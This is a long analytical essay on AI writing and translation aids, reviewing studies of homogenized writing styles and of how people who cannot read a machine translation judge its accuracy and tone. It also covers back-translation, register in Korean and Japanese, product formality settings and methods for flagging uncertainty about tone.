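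A larger model gave a similar result in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, as they typed.

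Among the writers who had AI suggestions, the suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of their texts compared with 59.4% for the Americans. But they tested this difference by resampling the same 260 texts 100 times and treating each resample as new data, which makes chance differences look significant. A gap of four points is well within chance for 260 texts, so the experiment supports the claim that Indian writers used suggestions more, but not that they corrected them more.

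A simple warning can reduce this reliance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) repeated two of the writing tasks with 149 Indians and Americans. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. The chart lowered the AI's share of the final text by an average of 20%. But most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on those values, so the chart can't have helped people much to spot bad ones. It seems to have made them write more themselves, which someone who doesn't know the language cannot do.

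### Slang in a second language

*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Ki, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people can judge what suits a reader. The 234 participants were fluent English speakers whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese. They learned eight recent English slang expressions and used each one in a message to an imaginary American friend. Depending on their group, they had an AI definition, an AI rewrite of an example in simpler English, an AI explanation of meaning and usage, a dictionary page or no help. Native speakers then rated the messages.

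The AI explanation, which covered aspects such as tone and audience, improved the ratings on every measure compared with no help. The simpler rewrite made participants more confident but did not reliably improve what they wrote. The clearest failures involved "reheat nachos", which means to produce a lesser version of an earlier work. The AI definition gave only the literal meaning, and one participant used the phrase to complain about a pizza that seemed reheated. Native speakers rated the message's appropriateness at an average of 1.5 out of 10. Another participant said of the help with unfamiliar terms, "I cannot judge whether it is correct."

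Participants also rated how appropriately other people's messages used the slang. Their ratings differed from native speakers' by an average of 2.22 points on a ten-point scale, and no form of help significantly reduced the gap. Help with writing a suitable message therefore did not make people better at judging whether a message was suitable, which a sender must do when checking an AI draft.

The participants wrote their own messages, so the experiment does not show how much of an AI draft they would have kept. Slang is also an unusually hard test because it changes quickly and native speakers disagree about it. Even messages by native speakers averaged only 7.67 for appropriateness.

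### Convergence of writing styles

Retention can also make different writers' emails more alike. If two people whose own emails would differ by 4 points each keep 90% of the same draft, their final emails differ by 0.4 points. In practice, people receive different drafts, so the effect depends on how similar those drafts are.

AI drafts appear to be fairly similar in tone. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), most emails written by language models were both formal and empathetic, while emails written by people varied much more. When a model rewrote the human emails, it moved them toward its own style, and the emails furthest from that style changed most. The retention formula predicts the same pattern when people edit AI drafts.

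Agarwal and colleagues measured whether AI help made Indian and American writing more alike. They used an AI model to represent each text as a list of numbers and compared Indian and American texts on the same topic. Average similarity, where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.48 without AI help to 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country. The Indians' texts moved toward the Americans' unaided writing more than the Americans' texts moved toward the Indians' unaided writing, though both effects were small.

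Some of the change was in content. For example, one Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while an AI-assisted text on the same festival was mostly about lights, sweets and family gatherings. The email to the boss is a better test of style because its topic was not specific to a culture. A simple classifier could tell Indian participants' emails from American participants' emails 82.9% of the time when they were written without AI, but only 60% of the time when they were written with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. The drop is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 53 unaided emails and 65 assisted ones.

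The paper describes this convergence as Westernisation. That term fits the food and festival texts, where the model first suggested pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. It fits the emails less well, because the most common suggestions there included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are stock business English in both countries. The Indian and American emails may have converged on an AI style that belongs to neither group.

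Such changes can still occur when people write the first draft themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models altered the meaning of people's texts even when asked only to correct the grammar. Heavy users in the study more often said the result was not in their own voice, unlike Baumler and colleagues' participants, who had spent time making the drafts their own.

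Convergence could make polite messages less informative. If most employees' emails contain the same apologies, a supervisor learns little from any one of them about how sorry the writer is. Sakai and colleagues suggest that readers may also come to expect the style they keep receiving, which would change the norm. If they are right, an email that native readers find too apologetic today may seem ordinary to them in a few years. Their experiment lasted a single session, so it could not test this.

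## Experiments with aids for users who cannot read the output

A sender who cannot read a draft can translate it back into English or ask another AI system to point out mistakes before deciding whether to send it. Researchers call such help "quality feedback" when it appears with the output and helps the user decide whether to rely on it. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) compared bilingual and non-bilingual users and found that non-bilingual users relied too heavily on faulty translations. They were not especially confident in the translations, but they had no way to evaluate them and did not know what else to do.

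### Twenty sentences for a Spanish-speaking neighbour

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Participants imagined they wanted to pass official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translated sentences, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an aid and answered both questions again. Each participant saw only one kind of aid, so 18 people tested each kind.

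One group saw error highlights, in which a program that predicts translation errors coloured suspect Spanish words by severity. Another group read an AI explanation, a couple of sentences from the language model Llama 3 70B (2024) assessing the translation. A third group saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English.

The last group saw a table of questions and answers. Llama 3 wrote questions about the English original and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the original described some patients' symptoms as very mild but the Spanish described them as severe, the question "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" would get two different answers. The table showed matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue, and users had to work out for themselves whether a difference mattered.

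A majority of five bilingual annotators had judged ten of the 20 translations safe to share. Five of these contained no errors, and five had harmless ones, such as a synonym or a misspelling. The other ten contained artificial errors, most of which changed, omitted or added information.

| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Good translations approved | Bad translations caught |
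|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| AI explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 13.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 18.9% | 7.22% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 7.78% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

The two columns of changes give percentages of all decisions in the group, and the last two columns show performance with the aid. The AI explanation led people to correct as many wrong decisions as the back-translation and the question table did. Its overall gain was smaller because it also led people to change nearly twice as many right decisions to wrong ones. Ki and colleagues call a change from right to wrong over-reliance. This narrow definition leaves out people who wrongly trusted a translation from the start and never changed their minds.

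The highlights helped least, and their gain was not statistically significant. They marked words that the participants could not read, and one participant complained that the tool "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean".

Participants were better at recognizing good translations than bad ones. Without any aid, they approved 73.3% of the good translations and caught 50.9% of the bad ones, about what they would have caught by guessing. Even with the question table, they would have shared 31% of the bad ones. Participants who read the AI explanation caught almost as many bad translations as those who used the table, but they approved slightly fewer good ones than unaided participants did, so the explanation may have made them more suspicious of all translations.

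Half of the translations in the experiment were bad, far more than most users would see. If only 50 in every 1,000 messages were bad and people with the question table performed as they did in the experiment, they would stop about 34 of the bad messages and 144 of the good ones. The share of bad messages among those sent would fall from 5% to about 2%, but four out of five warnings would be false alarms. A user who paid for a bilingual review after each warning might soon stop using the table.

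### Checking the reported gains

The paper reports that the aids improved accuracy by 8.32% on average. It also reports gains of 9.31% for the AI explanation, 18.7% for back-translation and 16.1% for the question table. These figures do not seem to be all of the same kind, because the average would then require the highlights to have lowered accuracy by about 11%, and they raised it.

The accuracy figures in the appendix show that the larger numbers are relative gains, which explains the discrepancy. For example, a rise from 63.4% to 69.3% is 5.9 percentage points, or 9.3% of the starting value. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points with highlights, 5.9 with the explanation, 11.3 with back-translation and 10.6 with the question table, an average of 8.3 points. The average relative gain would be about 13%.

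The ranking of the aids is less certain than it appears in the table. The group with the question table was already the most accurate before it saw any aid, and back-translation produced a slightly larger gain. Ki and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the question table and back-translation. They found the question table significantly better than the AI explanation, but their standard errors match those for 360 independent decisions per group, when only 18 people in each group made those decisions. The appendix gives wider ranges of 68% to 85% for the question table and 63% to 76% for the explanation. Given those ranges, the difference could easily be due to chance.

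The experiment also had no group that reread the sentence without an aid. Some people might have corrected a few mistakes just by rereading.

### Accuracy weighted by confidence

Confidence matters because a doubtful user may ask someone else, while a confident one will simply send the message. Ki and colleagues therefore also measured confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision earns the person's confidence rating divided by five, and a wrong decision loses the same amount:

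*CWA = average of (s × c / 5)*

Here *c* is confidence from 1 to 5, and *s* is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone makes two right decisions, with confidence 5 and 2, and one wrong decision, with confidence 4. The score is (1 + 0.4 − 0.8) / 3, or 0.2. If their confidence in the wrong decision had been only 1, the score would be (1 + 0.4 − 0.2) / 3, or 0.4.

The score rose from 0.156 to 0.239 with highlights, from 0.232 to 0.353 with the explanation, from 0.188 to 0.388 with back-translation and from 0.282 to 0.488 with the question table. The average rise was 15.3 points if the maximum score counts as 100, compared with 8.3 points for accuracy. This difference is not evidence of better-judged confidence, although the paper concludes from it that the aids did more for well-judged confidence than for accuracy alone. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, while the score runs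 from −1 to 1, so for people who are always fully confident, an 8.3-point rise in accuracy would raise the score by 16.6 points.

The measure can also reward confidence that a person has not earned. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for one decision is

*(2p − 1) × c / 5*

If someone is more likely to be right than wrong, a higher confidence rating raises their expected score. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 on average if they always rate their confidence 3, and 0.20 if they always rate it 5. An aid that only made this person more confident would therefore appear to have helped.

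Users' opinions of an aid are also a poor guide to how well it works. Participants rated the AI explanation, back-translation and the question table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5 each, although the AI explanation misled them more often than the other two. The same caution applies to the finding in *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication* (2024) that over 60% of participants in each of three languages found warnings about faulty translations helpful.

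### Earlier experiments with back-translation

Back-translation had a mixed record before Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*. They had 52 English speakers write requests for online forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and a program translated the requests into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword their English until they were satisfied. Depending on the task, they saw a back-translation, highlights on words that might cause trouble, suggested rewordings, some combination of these, or no aid.

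Back-translation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations. Native speakers rated their overall quality at 4.24 out of 5 when participants had only a back-translation and 4.17 when they had no aid. Across the whole experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

The participants' revisions help explain the small effect. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", which the program translated into Czech as teaching him "Englishman", and changing the phrase to "English language" solved the problem. Among people who had only a back-translation and revised their text, the translation matched their English better after the revision, by 0.33 points. But their new English matched the message they were supposed to send less well, by 0.24 points, so most of the benefit disappeared. The translations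 were also good to begin with, which left little to improve. The experiment did not ask people to accept or reject a translation, so it does not show whether back-translation helps them decide.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey in which 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give patients Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions. They first judged the sentences unaided. Then 35 saw back-translations, and 30 saw labels from a program that estimated how much of the meaning each translation had kept.

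Only the quality labels significantly improved confidence-weighted accuracy, but back-translation was better at exposing dangerous errors. For a badly translated instruction to take two antibiotics, 94% of physicians with a back-translation correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with a quality label. For the sentence "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%. The program that produced the labels had wrongly rated two of the nine riskiest translations as fully consistent with the English.

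Back-translation may have helped physicians catch errors partly by making them more suspicious of every translation. Physicians who saw back-translations did worse than the other group at approving adequate translations, and anyone who rejected every translation would catch every error. Back-translations can also contain their own mistakes. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, notes that Japanese often omits subjects and that programs translating into English may supply the wrong pronoun. A sender who sees "he" where they wrote "you" can't tell whether the mistake is in the translation or the back-translation.

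These experiments used older translation systems, and each measured something different. In the two that tested decisions, back-translation helped people catch errors that changed the English meaning. The Czech and Estonian experiment had fewer such errors, and the extra confidence was only weakly related to translation quality.

### Why back-translation can miss tone

All the bad translations in the Spanish experiment had errors of meaning, and annotators in the medical experiment judged whether the Chinese conveyed the English meaning. Neither experiment tested for errors of register, and the results probably do not apply to such errors, because English may have no way to show them.

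The three Korean versions of the request to the client, for example, all translate back to nearly the same question. The question table has the same weakness because it takes its answers from the back-translation. The report is due on Friday in all three versions, so every row would match. A sender about to send the intimate version to a client would see only orange answers and might feel more confident than before.

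This is an inference from how the aids work, since neither team tested them on register, but published translations contain many sentences that differ in register and share the same English meaning. Feely and colleagues give three Japanese versions of "There are many shops near the train station" that differ only in the final verb: informal *aru*, polite *arimasu* and formal *gozaimasu*. Each formal and informal pair in the CoCoA-MT test likewise shares one English original. A translation program might word its English slightly differently for each version, but the sender would have no reason to read that as a difference in rank or closeness.

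Back-translation does preserve some tone, mainly when separate words carry it. *Translating Politeness Across Cultures* (2021), a study of Hindi and English, makes a similar distinction between cases where politeness carries over and cases where a polite sentence becomes neutral. Apologies, thanks, titles and family names usually have English equivalents. If a Japanese email addresses a supervisor by first name, the back-translation will probably show the first name too. The Korean order *Dangjang bonaesipsio* would come back as "Send it at once", which is just as curt in English.

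Even when a back-translation preserves the tone, the sender may misjudge it by applying English norms. Someone who doesn't know that Japanese business emails call for family names will see nothing wrong with a first name. Conversely, an American who read a back-translation of an email like Sakai and colleagues' indirect draft might ask the AI system to remove apologies that a Japanese supervisor would expect.

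An accurate back-translation can suggest the wrong meaning. Tenzer and colleagues describe a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and answers *kanō desu* ("It is possible"). The employee may be signalling hesitation, but an American would probably take the answer as a yes.

Occasionally a formal expression is misleading when translated back. In another of Feely and colleagues' examples, the informal and polite versions use a verb that means "to fight", while the humble version uses a phrase they gloss as "to do battle". A sender who saw "do battle" in a back-translation would probably think the message had become more aggressive.

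People use back-translation to judge tone. In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) watched 22 Korean students write English emails with an AI tool that suggested rewordings. The students could see each suggestion translated into Korean, and ten believed the quality of the Korean roughly matched that of the English. One rejected any suggestion whose Korean translation sounded odd.

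That belief is risky when judging tone, because the translation program had to choose the Korean speech level. A student who found the Korean too casual might have been reacting to that choice rather than to the English. The students could read some English and had other aids, including AI explanations of tone. The researchers did not measure whether the students judged tone correctly.

### Explanations of tone

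The AI explanation did worse than back-translation in the Spanish experiment but might do better with tone. A model that reads the Korean can comment on the ending directly, while a back-translation may drop it. Error highlights might also mark the ending, but the sender would need an explanation to know what was wrong. Explanations and highlights both depend on how well the model judges register, and AI judges of Korean often confused the two polite levels.

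The slang experiment by Ki and colleagues partly tested explanations, which improved participants' own messages but not their judgement of other people's. Each participant judged two messages per expression, a rather poor one that native speakers rated 5.9 out of 10 for appropriateness on average and a very good one that they rated 9.6. Participants' average error was more than half the difference between those two scores.

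Those participants were fluent in English and could compare the explanation with the message, but a sender who cannot read Korean has to trust the explanation. On the other hand, an explanation of the particular draft might help more than the slang explanations, which described an expression in general and did not assess the message participants had to judge.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who cannot read a message can catch register errors in it. The closest is probably *SADAS*, by Hua, Li and colleagues (2024), which presents a system for spoken conversations between people who share neither a language nor a culture. The system translates each remark and checks it for violations of social norms. If it finds a serious violation, it shows the speaker a more suitable wording and the reason for the change, and the speaker chooses which version to send. If the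 violation seems minor, the system sends its own wording automatically.

Hua and colleagues tested the system in 40 role-played conversations between English and Mandarin speakers, and used the speakers' choices to evaluate its suggested wordings. A speaker's preference for the new wording doesn't show that they could tell whether the original was rude, because they could not read either version in Chinese and may have been persuaded by the reason given. In a separate test on written Chinese dialogues, 81% of the system's warnings were correct, but it found only 68% of the norm violations, so a speaker would get no warning about nearly a third of them. These figures come from language models of 2022 and 2023, so current ones may do better.

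### A question table about social facts

The question table could be adapted to tone if it asked about the relationship a message implies. Senders cannot tell which Korean ending is right, but they usually know whether the reader is a friend, a stranger or a boss. They could answer a few questions about the relationship before seeing the draft. A language model would then answer the same questions from the Korean text.

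The model should see neither the English original nor the sender's answers, because it might repeat what they suggest instead of reading the Korean. A back-translation cannot stand in for the Korean either, since it may have lost the relevant forms. For the request to the client in Seoul, the table might look like this:

| Question | Sender's answer | Reading of the hae version | Reading of the hapsyo version |
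|---|---|---|---|
| How close are the writer and the reader? | They have never met | Close friends or family | Not close, or in a formal setting |
| Whom does this treat as senior? | The client | Nobody | The reader, or neither |
| Is it an order, a question or a hint? | A question | A question | A question |
| How does it soften the request? | It need not do much | Only by asking | By asking and by honouring the reader |

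The first two rows show the sender that the hae version treats a stranger as a friend, which no comparison of English texts would reveal. These rows correspond to distance and power in Brown and Levinson's formula, while the last two concern how the writer handles the imposition. The sender could also use the table to catch the problem with *Dangjang bonaesipsio*. Its ending fits the client, but the answer to the third question would be "an order".

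The haeyo version would be harder to describe, since it suits both equals and ordinary business contacts. The model would have to list several relationships, and a table that allowed only one would cause false alarms. The same problem arises with the married couple who used honorific levels with each other. A reading of "not close" would match the usual meaning of those forms but not what they meant to that couple.

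The table would also depend on facts the sender may not know, such as the client's age or exact rank. It would show only which relationship the wording implies, not how the client would react. A client might accept a casual message from a foreigner, or dislike a formal one after ten years of friendly contact.

### How to test the table

A new experiment could adapt the sandwiching test of politeness to follow the Spanish experiment's procedure. Participants would see one Korean draft, rather than choosing among several, and decide whether to send it or ask a Korean reader first. Some drafts would suit the relationship, and others would each contain one error of politeness or register, such as an intimate ending for a new client, a stiffly formal ending for an old friend or a brusque order with a polite ending. A few would have ordinary errors of meaning, such as the wrong day.

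Participants would decide first without help and then with one of four aids: a back-translation, the original kind of question table, the social question table or an AI explanation of tone. Another group would decide again without an aid, to show how much a second look helps by itself. Korean readers would again rate the messages, and the analysis would separately report any messages that they were split on.

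An experiment with Korean would need larger groups than the Spanish experiment had. The range reported for the question-table group implies that the standard deviation of individual accuracy was about 16 percentage points. If people varied as much with Korean, each group would need roughly 45 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two aids. The number of messages also matters, because an aid might work for one kind of error and fail for another.

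If the argument about back-translation is right, back-translations should help participants catch the wrong day and the brusque order but not the wrong endings, and might even make them more confident about messages with wrong endings. The social table should help with the endings if the model's answers about them are correct. To check this, researchers could give half of the participants in that group answers written by Korean speakers. If participants caught the wrong endings with those answers but not with the model's, the model would need to improve. If they missed the endings even with the human answers, the problem would be the questions or how participants used the table.

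## How tools could flag uncertainty about tone

The social question table would apply the same checks to every draft. A tool could interrupt less often by flagging only uncertain choices, such as which ending to give a Korean verb. How it should handle each one depends on who can resolve the uncertainty.

### Who can settle the doubt

The sender can often resolve uncertainty about tone, for example when the right tone depends on whether the client is a stranger or a contact of ten years. The tool should then ask. *Case Study* (2020), a discussion of ethics in language technology, gives a similar example from Hindi, which has different words for a maternal and a paternal aunt. A program translating "aunt" into Hindi should ask which one the sender means.

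Native speakers sometimes disagree about which tone is right. Two Koreans who know everything about the sender and the client may still prefer different polite speech levels. A sender who knows no Korean is poorly placed to choose between them without help. The tool would do better to show both versions, describe how each tends to come across and, if its makers have the data, give the share of Korean readers who would be content with each.

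Uncertainty about tone can also come from the model's weakness in a language. More facts about the client won't fix that, and several versions from the same model may share the same flaw. In this case, the tool should warn the sender and suggest having a bilingual reader check the message or writing in a language both people know.

Such a warning has to be specific to the model and the language. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture that native speakers wrote in eleven languages. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63 out of 100 in Korean but 17 in Thai, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74 in Korean and 71 in Thai. The questions are about facts rather than tone, but the scores show that a sender who gets good results in one language can't assume the same model is reliable in another.

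### What current products offer

The oldest kind of control is a formality switch. In DeepL, a translation program, it covers ten languages, including German but not Korean. Subscribers can choose a setting, and everyone else gets the automatic one. DeepL says this setting detects the formality of the original and applies it to the translation. An American who writes casual emails to everyone could therefore address a new German customer with the informal *du*.

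DeepL has a separate setting for Japanese that switches between a plain and a polite tone. It recommends the polite tone, with sentences ending in *desu* or *masu*, for business emails and for superiors, colleagues and people the writer is not close to. The plain tone suits friends, but it also suits academic papers and news articles, so "plain" does not mean "informal". Other software that uses DeepL can obscure this distinction. In XTM Cloud, a translation management program, the menu labels the plain tone "Less" and the polite tone "More" under the heading "Formality", according to the help page *DeepL Translator*. Someone translating a research paper might reasonably choose "More" and get the polite tone, which DeepL recommends for business emails.

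Naver, the Korean company behind the translation program Papago, offers an honorific setting for Korean. Naver Cloud's developer guide, *Text translation*, says the setting is off by default. It can only be on or off, so it cannot cover three common Korean speech levels, and it does not affect terms from a customer's own glossary. AWS's *Setting formality in Amazon Translate* describes a similar choice between formal and informal, which applies to every sentence of a translation.

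A formality setting can also fail without the sender knowing. Docs.rs' *deepl-openapi 2.7.1*, which documents a way for programmers to use DeepL, lists an option that requests formal language where DeepL supports it and uses the default elsewhere. Unless the programmer adds a message, a sender who ticked "formal" won't know when the setting had no effect.

All these switches leave the sender to work out which setting suits the reader. Researchers have looked for ways for tools to ask instead. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) tested when language models should ask for clarification, partly on sentences whose translation depends on missing context. *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023) included formality among the ambiguities to resolve, using short English subtitles that contained "you" or "your". That selection suits French and German but would miss most of the problem in Korean or Japanese,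 where a sentence with neither word, such as "The report is late", also needs a speech level.

DeepL turned the idea into a product called Clarify, which asks the user about ambiguous passages before settling the translation. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* reported it in March 2025. According to DeepL's *Clarify*, it works between English and German and covers gender, idioms, numbers and dates, among other things. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes how the team collected example questions, some about formality, from its language experts. Early prototypes took 20 seconds to produce questions, and the released version takes about two. The team also groups questions so that a user doesn't have to state a lawyer's gender repeatedly.

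Clarify suits questions the sender can answer, such as whether a doctor is a woman, which the sender usually knows. "Formal or informal?" is harder, because a sender who doesn't know German customs can only guess. It would be better to ask whether the two people already call each other by first name. A lack of questions could also mislead the sender, because Clarify only asks about the ambiguities it finds. One of the engineers, Simon Lenz, nevertheless says that seeing its questions lets him be confident that no ambiguities remain.

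Other products offer alternative translations. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, announced that Google Translate would show different ways to phrase a translation, with tips on when to use each. An "understand" button gives an overview of the nuances, and an "ask" button lets the user describe a situation. eWeek's *OpenAI Quietly Rolls Out ChatGPT Translate to Take on Google* describes that tool's presets, such as "business formal", and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate* adds that choosing one takes the user to the ordinary chatbot.

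Labels that describe situations instead of grammar come closest to what a sender needs. The sender can decide that "for a client you have just met" is the right description, but must still trust that the Korean text under it fits that description.

Recipients get even less help. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* describes how the social network X began automatically translating posts to and from Japanese in March 2026. Nothing marks the uncertain parts of a translation, such as a subject the software added because the Japanese sentence left it out. Robertson and Díaz suggest making machine translation more visible so that people blame each other less for its errors. But they also point out that a visible label reveals that someone doesn't speak the language, which some people would rather keep private.

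### Sampling ten translations

A tool could look for doubtful choices by translating the same message several times. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the versions will differ where several wordings are about equally likely.

For the request to the client, the tool would generate ten Korean translations separately, and a small program would classify the speech level of each from its verb endings. The tool would then calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the translations are spread over the levels:

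*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of translations at level *i*. If six of ten translations are in hapsyo and four are in haeyo, the entropy is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. This is close to the 1 bit that an even split between two levels would give, so the tool prompts the sender for information about the client. If all ten are in hapsyo, the entropy is 0 bits and the tool shows no prompt.

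A split between hapsyo and haeyo gets the same score as a split between hapsyo and the intimate hae, although the client might not notice the difference in one case and might take offence in the other. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, used a version of entropy that allows for this by counting similar translations as partly the same:

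*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ (Σ pⱼ sᵢⱼ)*

The similarity *sᵢⱼ* runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). They used a language model to measure the similarity of whole sentences, but a tool for Korean could use Korean readers' ratings of how interchangeable two speech levels are. If those readers rate hapsyo and haeyo at 0.8, the six-to-four split between them scores 0.15 bits. If they rate hapsyo and hae at 0, the same split between those two levels scores 0.97 bits.

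The classification can also be wrong. *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* sorted its French examples partly by treating verbs in *-ez* as formal, but French speakers also use that ending when addressing several close friends. Korean endings are easier to sort by rule, but sorting them does not show whether a message is brusque.

The most serious weakness is that ten matching translations may all be wrong. This can happen by chance, since a model that uses haeyo 10% of the time will still produce ten hapsyo translations in a row about 35% of the time. A larger sample would make that less likely, but it would not help if the model makes the same unsupported assumption every time.

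Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew 128 translations of each English sentence from older translation models and checked whether the noun was masculine or feminine. In one sentence, a mechanic called to say that "they" had completed the repair. Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender, so the translations should have varied. The OPUS-MT models produced only masculine nouns in Spanish, French, Russian and Ukrainian.

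When the sentence had "she" instead, the Spanish model wrote a feminine noun in 43 of the 128 translations. If the rest were masculine, the entropy over gender was 0.92 bits. A tool that relied on entropy would have asked about the mechanic's gender when the sentence specified it, but not when it was ambiguous.

The wider results were mixed. By the similarity-based measure, the Spanish and French models varied more on clear sentences than on ambiguous ones, the opposite of what a useful uncertainty signal should show. Most of the Ukrainian and Russian models varied more on the ambiguous sentences, even though they translated less accurately. A more accurate model is therefore not necessarily better at revealing ambiguity. These models are small and old, and the results concern gender rather than politeness, but defaulting to a masculine noun is similar to defaulting to one speech level.

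A tool could catch some of these defaults by changing the facts before it samples. It would generate ten translations with "they have never met" added to the instructions, then ten more with "they are old friends" instead. If the endings change from hapsyo to hae, the level depends on something the sender hasn't mentioned, and the tool should prompt the sender for it, even if the original ten translations were all alike.

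This would also help show who can settle each doubt. If the outputs split six to four before the sender answers and all ten agree afterward, the missing fact was probably the cause. If the split remains, either Korean custom leaves the choice open or the model has learned it poorly, and only Korean readers could tell the tool's makers which is true. The method would still miss a model that is consistently wrong about how Koreans write to old friends.

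### Stated confidence and flagged passages

A model's stated confidence may be too unreliable for flagging uncertainty, although asking for it would be simpler. Chen and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on the questions about local culture. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 percentage points for GPT-5.2, which Chen and colleagues single out as the best calibrated, and 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate.

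Those figures probably exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because questions chosen for difficulty will make almost any model look overconfident. The question writers were encouraged to try their questions on commercial models first, and the researchers reviewed any that three models answered too easily. Even so, a model can't warn a sender about a hard question if it doesn't recognise that the question is hard.

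Chen and colleagues also sampled up to 32 answers to each question. A model often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, an inconsistency that a sampling tool can detect. Where a model knew little, even its best answers scored poorly. Web searches didn't reliably fill the gaps. They raised GPT-5.2's score by 4 or 5 points and left DeepSeek V3.2's unchanged.

A model can give no definite answer instead of guessing, but this can reduce its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no definite answer to 18% of the questions, a wrong answer to 34% and a right answer to 48%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 39%, 22% and 40%.

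No study appears to have measured whether sampling or stated confidence predicts errors of tone. A tool's makers could test this by having Korean readers judge a few hundred drafts. If the readers rejected 8% of the drafts for which all ten samples agreed, the tool could treat such agreement as an 8% chance of error instead of none.

Models have been better at detecting that a sentence contains a problem than at locating it. In *Assessing LLMs for Culturally Sensitive Communication in European Portuguese*, Vieira, Amaro and Nixon (2026) gave three small open models 60 Portuguese sentences, half of them problematic. The problems included insults, stereotypes and provocations, such as telling opponents of a measure that they live in a completely different world. Each model had to judge whether there was a problem, mark the words responsible, name the type of problem and suggest a neutral wording.

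The best model correctly sorted 91.67% of the sentences into problematic and neutral. The overlap between the words marked by the models and those marked by linguists was much lower, at 0.65, 0.55 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models identified the right type of problem only 1–8% of the time, partly because the categories overlap so much that the human experts often chose different ones.

A sender who can't read Portuguese could therefore rely fairly well on the tool's warnings, but not on its explanations. The tool would highlight some of the wrong words and usually give a reason the linguists would not have given. The sender could still treat a warning as a cue to find a bilingual reader. Vieira and colleagues also consider the models better suited to flagging than to explaining.

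The paper also concludes that the models beat non-experts, but its figures for the non-experts are inconsistent. It reports that non-experts flagged no neutral sentences by mistake and caught 70% of the problematic ones. With 30 sentences of each kind, their accuracy would be 85%, but the paper gives it as 36.7%. The test was also small, and it covered offensive content in political language rather than speech levels or the stiffness of an email.

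### When a question is worth the interruption

Even a good question costs the sender time and attention. A tool should ask when

*p × C × f > c*

where *p* is the chance that the draft contains an error of tone, *C* is the cost of that error, *f* is the chance that asking fixes it, and *c* is the cost of asking. All the costs need the same unit. Here it is the number of minutes the sender would give up to avoid the error or the question, and the figures are invented.

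| | Note to a friend | Letter to a client |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of the error (*C*) | 5 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Chance that asking fixes it (*f*) | 80% | 80% |
| Expected saving (*p × C × f*) | 0.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Should the tool ask? | No | Yes |

The model is equally likely to be wrong when writing to the friend or the client, but the friend will laugh off an odd ending. Asking is worthwhile for the friend only when the chance of an error exceeds 12.5%, while 0.2% is enough for the client. A tool that uses one threshold for all messages will ask too much about some and too little about others. To apply the right threshold, a tool needs information about who the recipient is.

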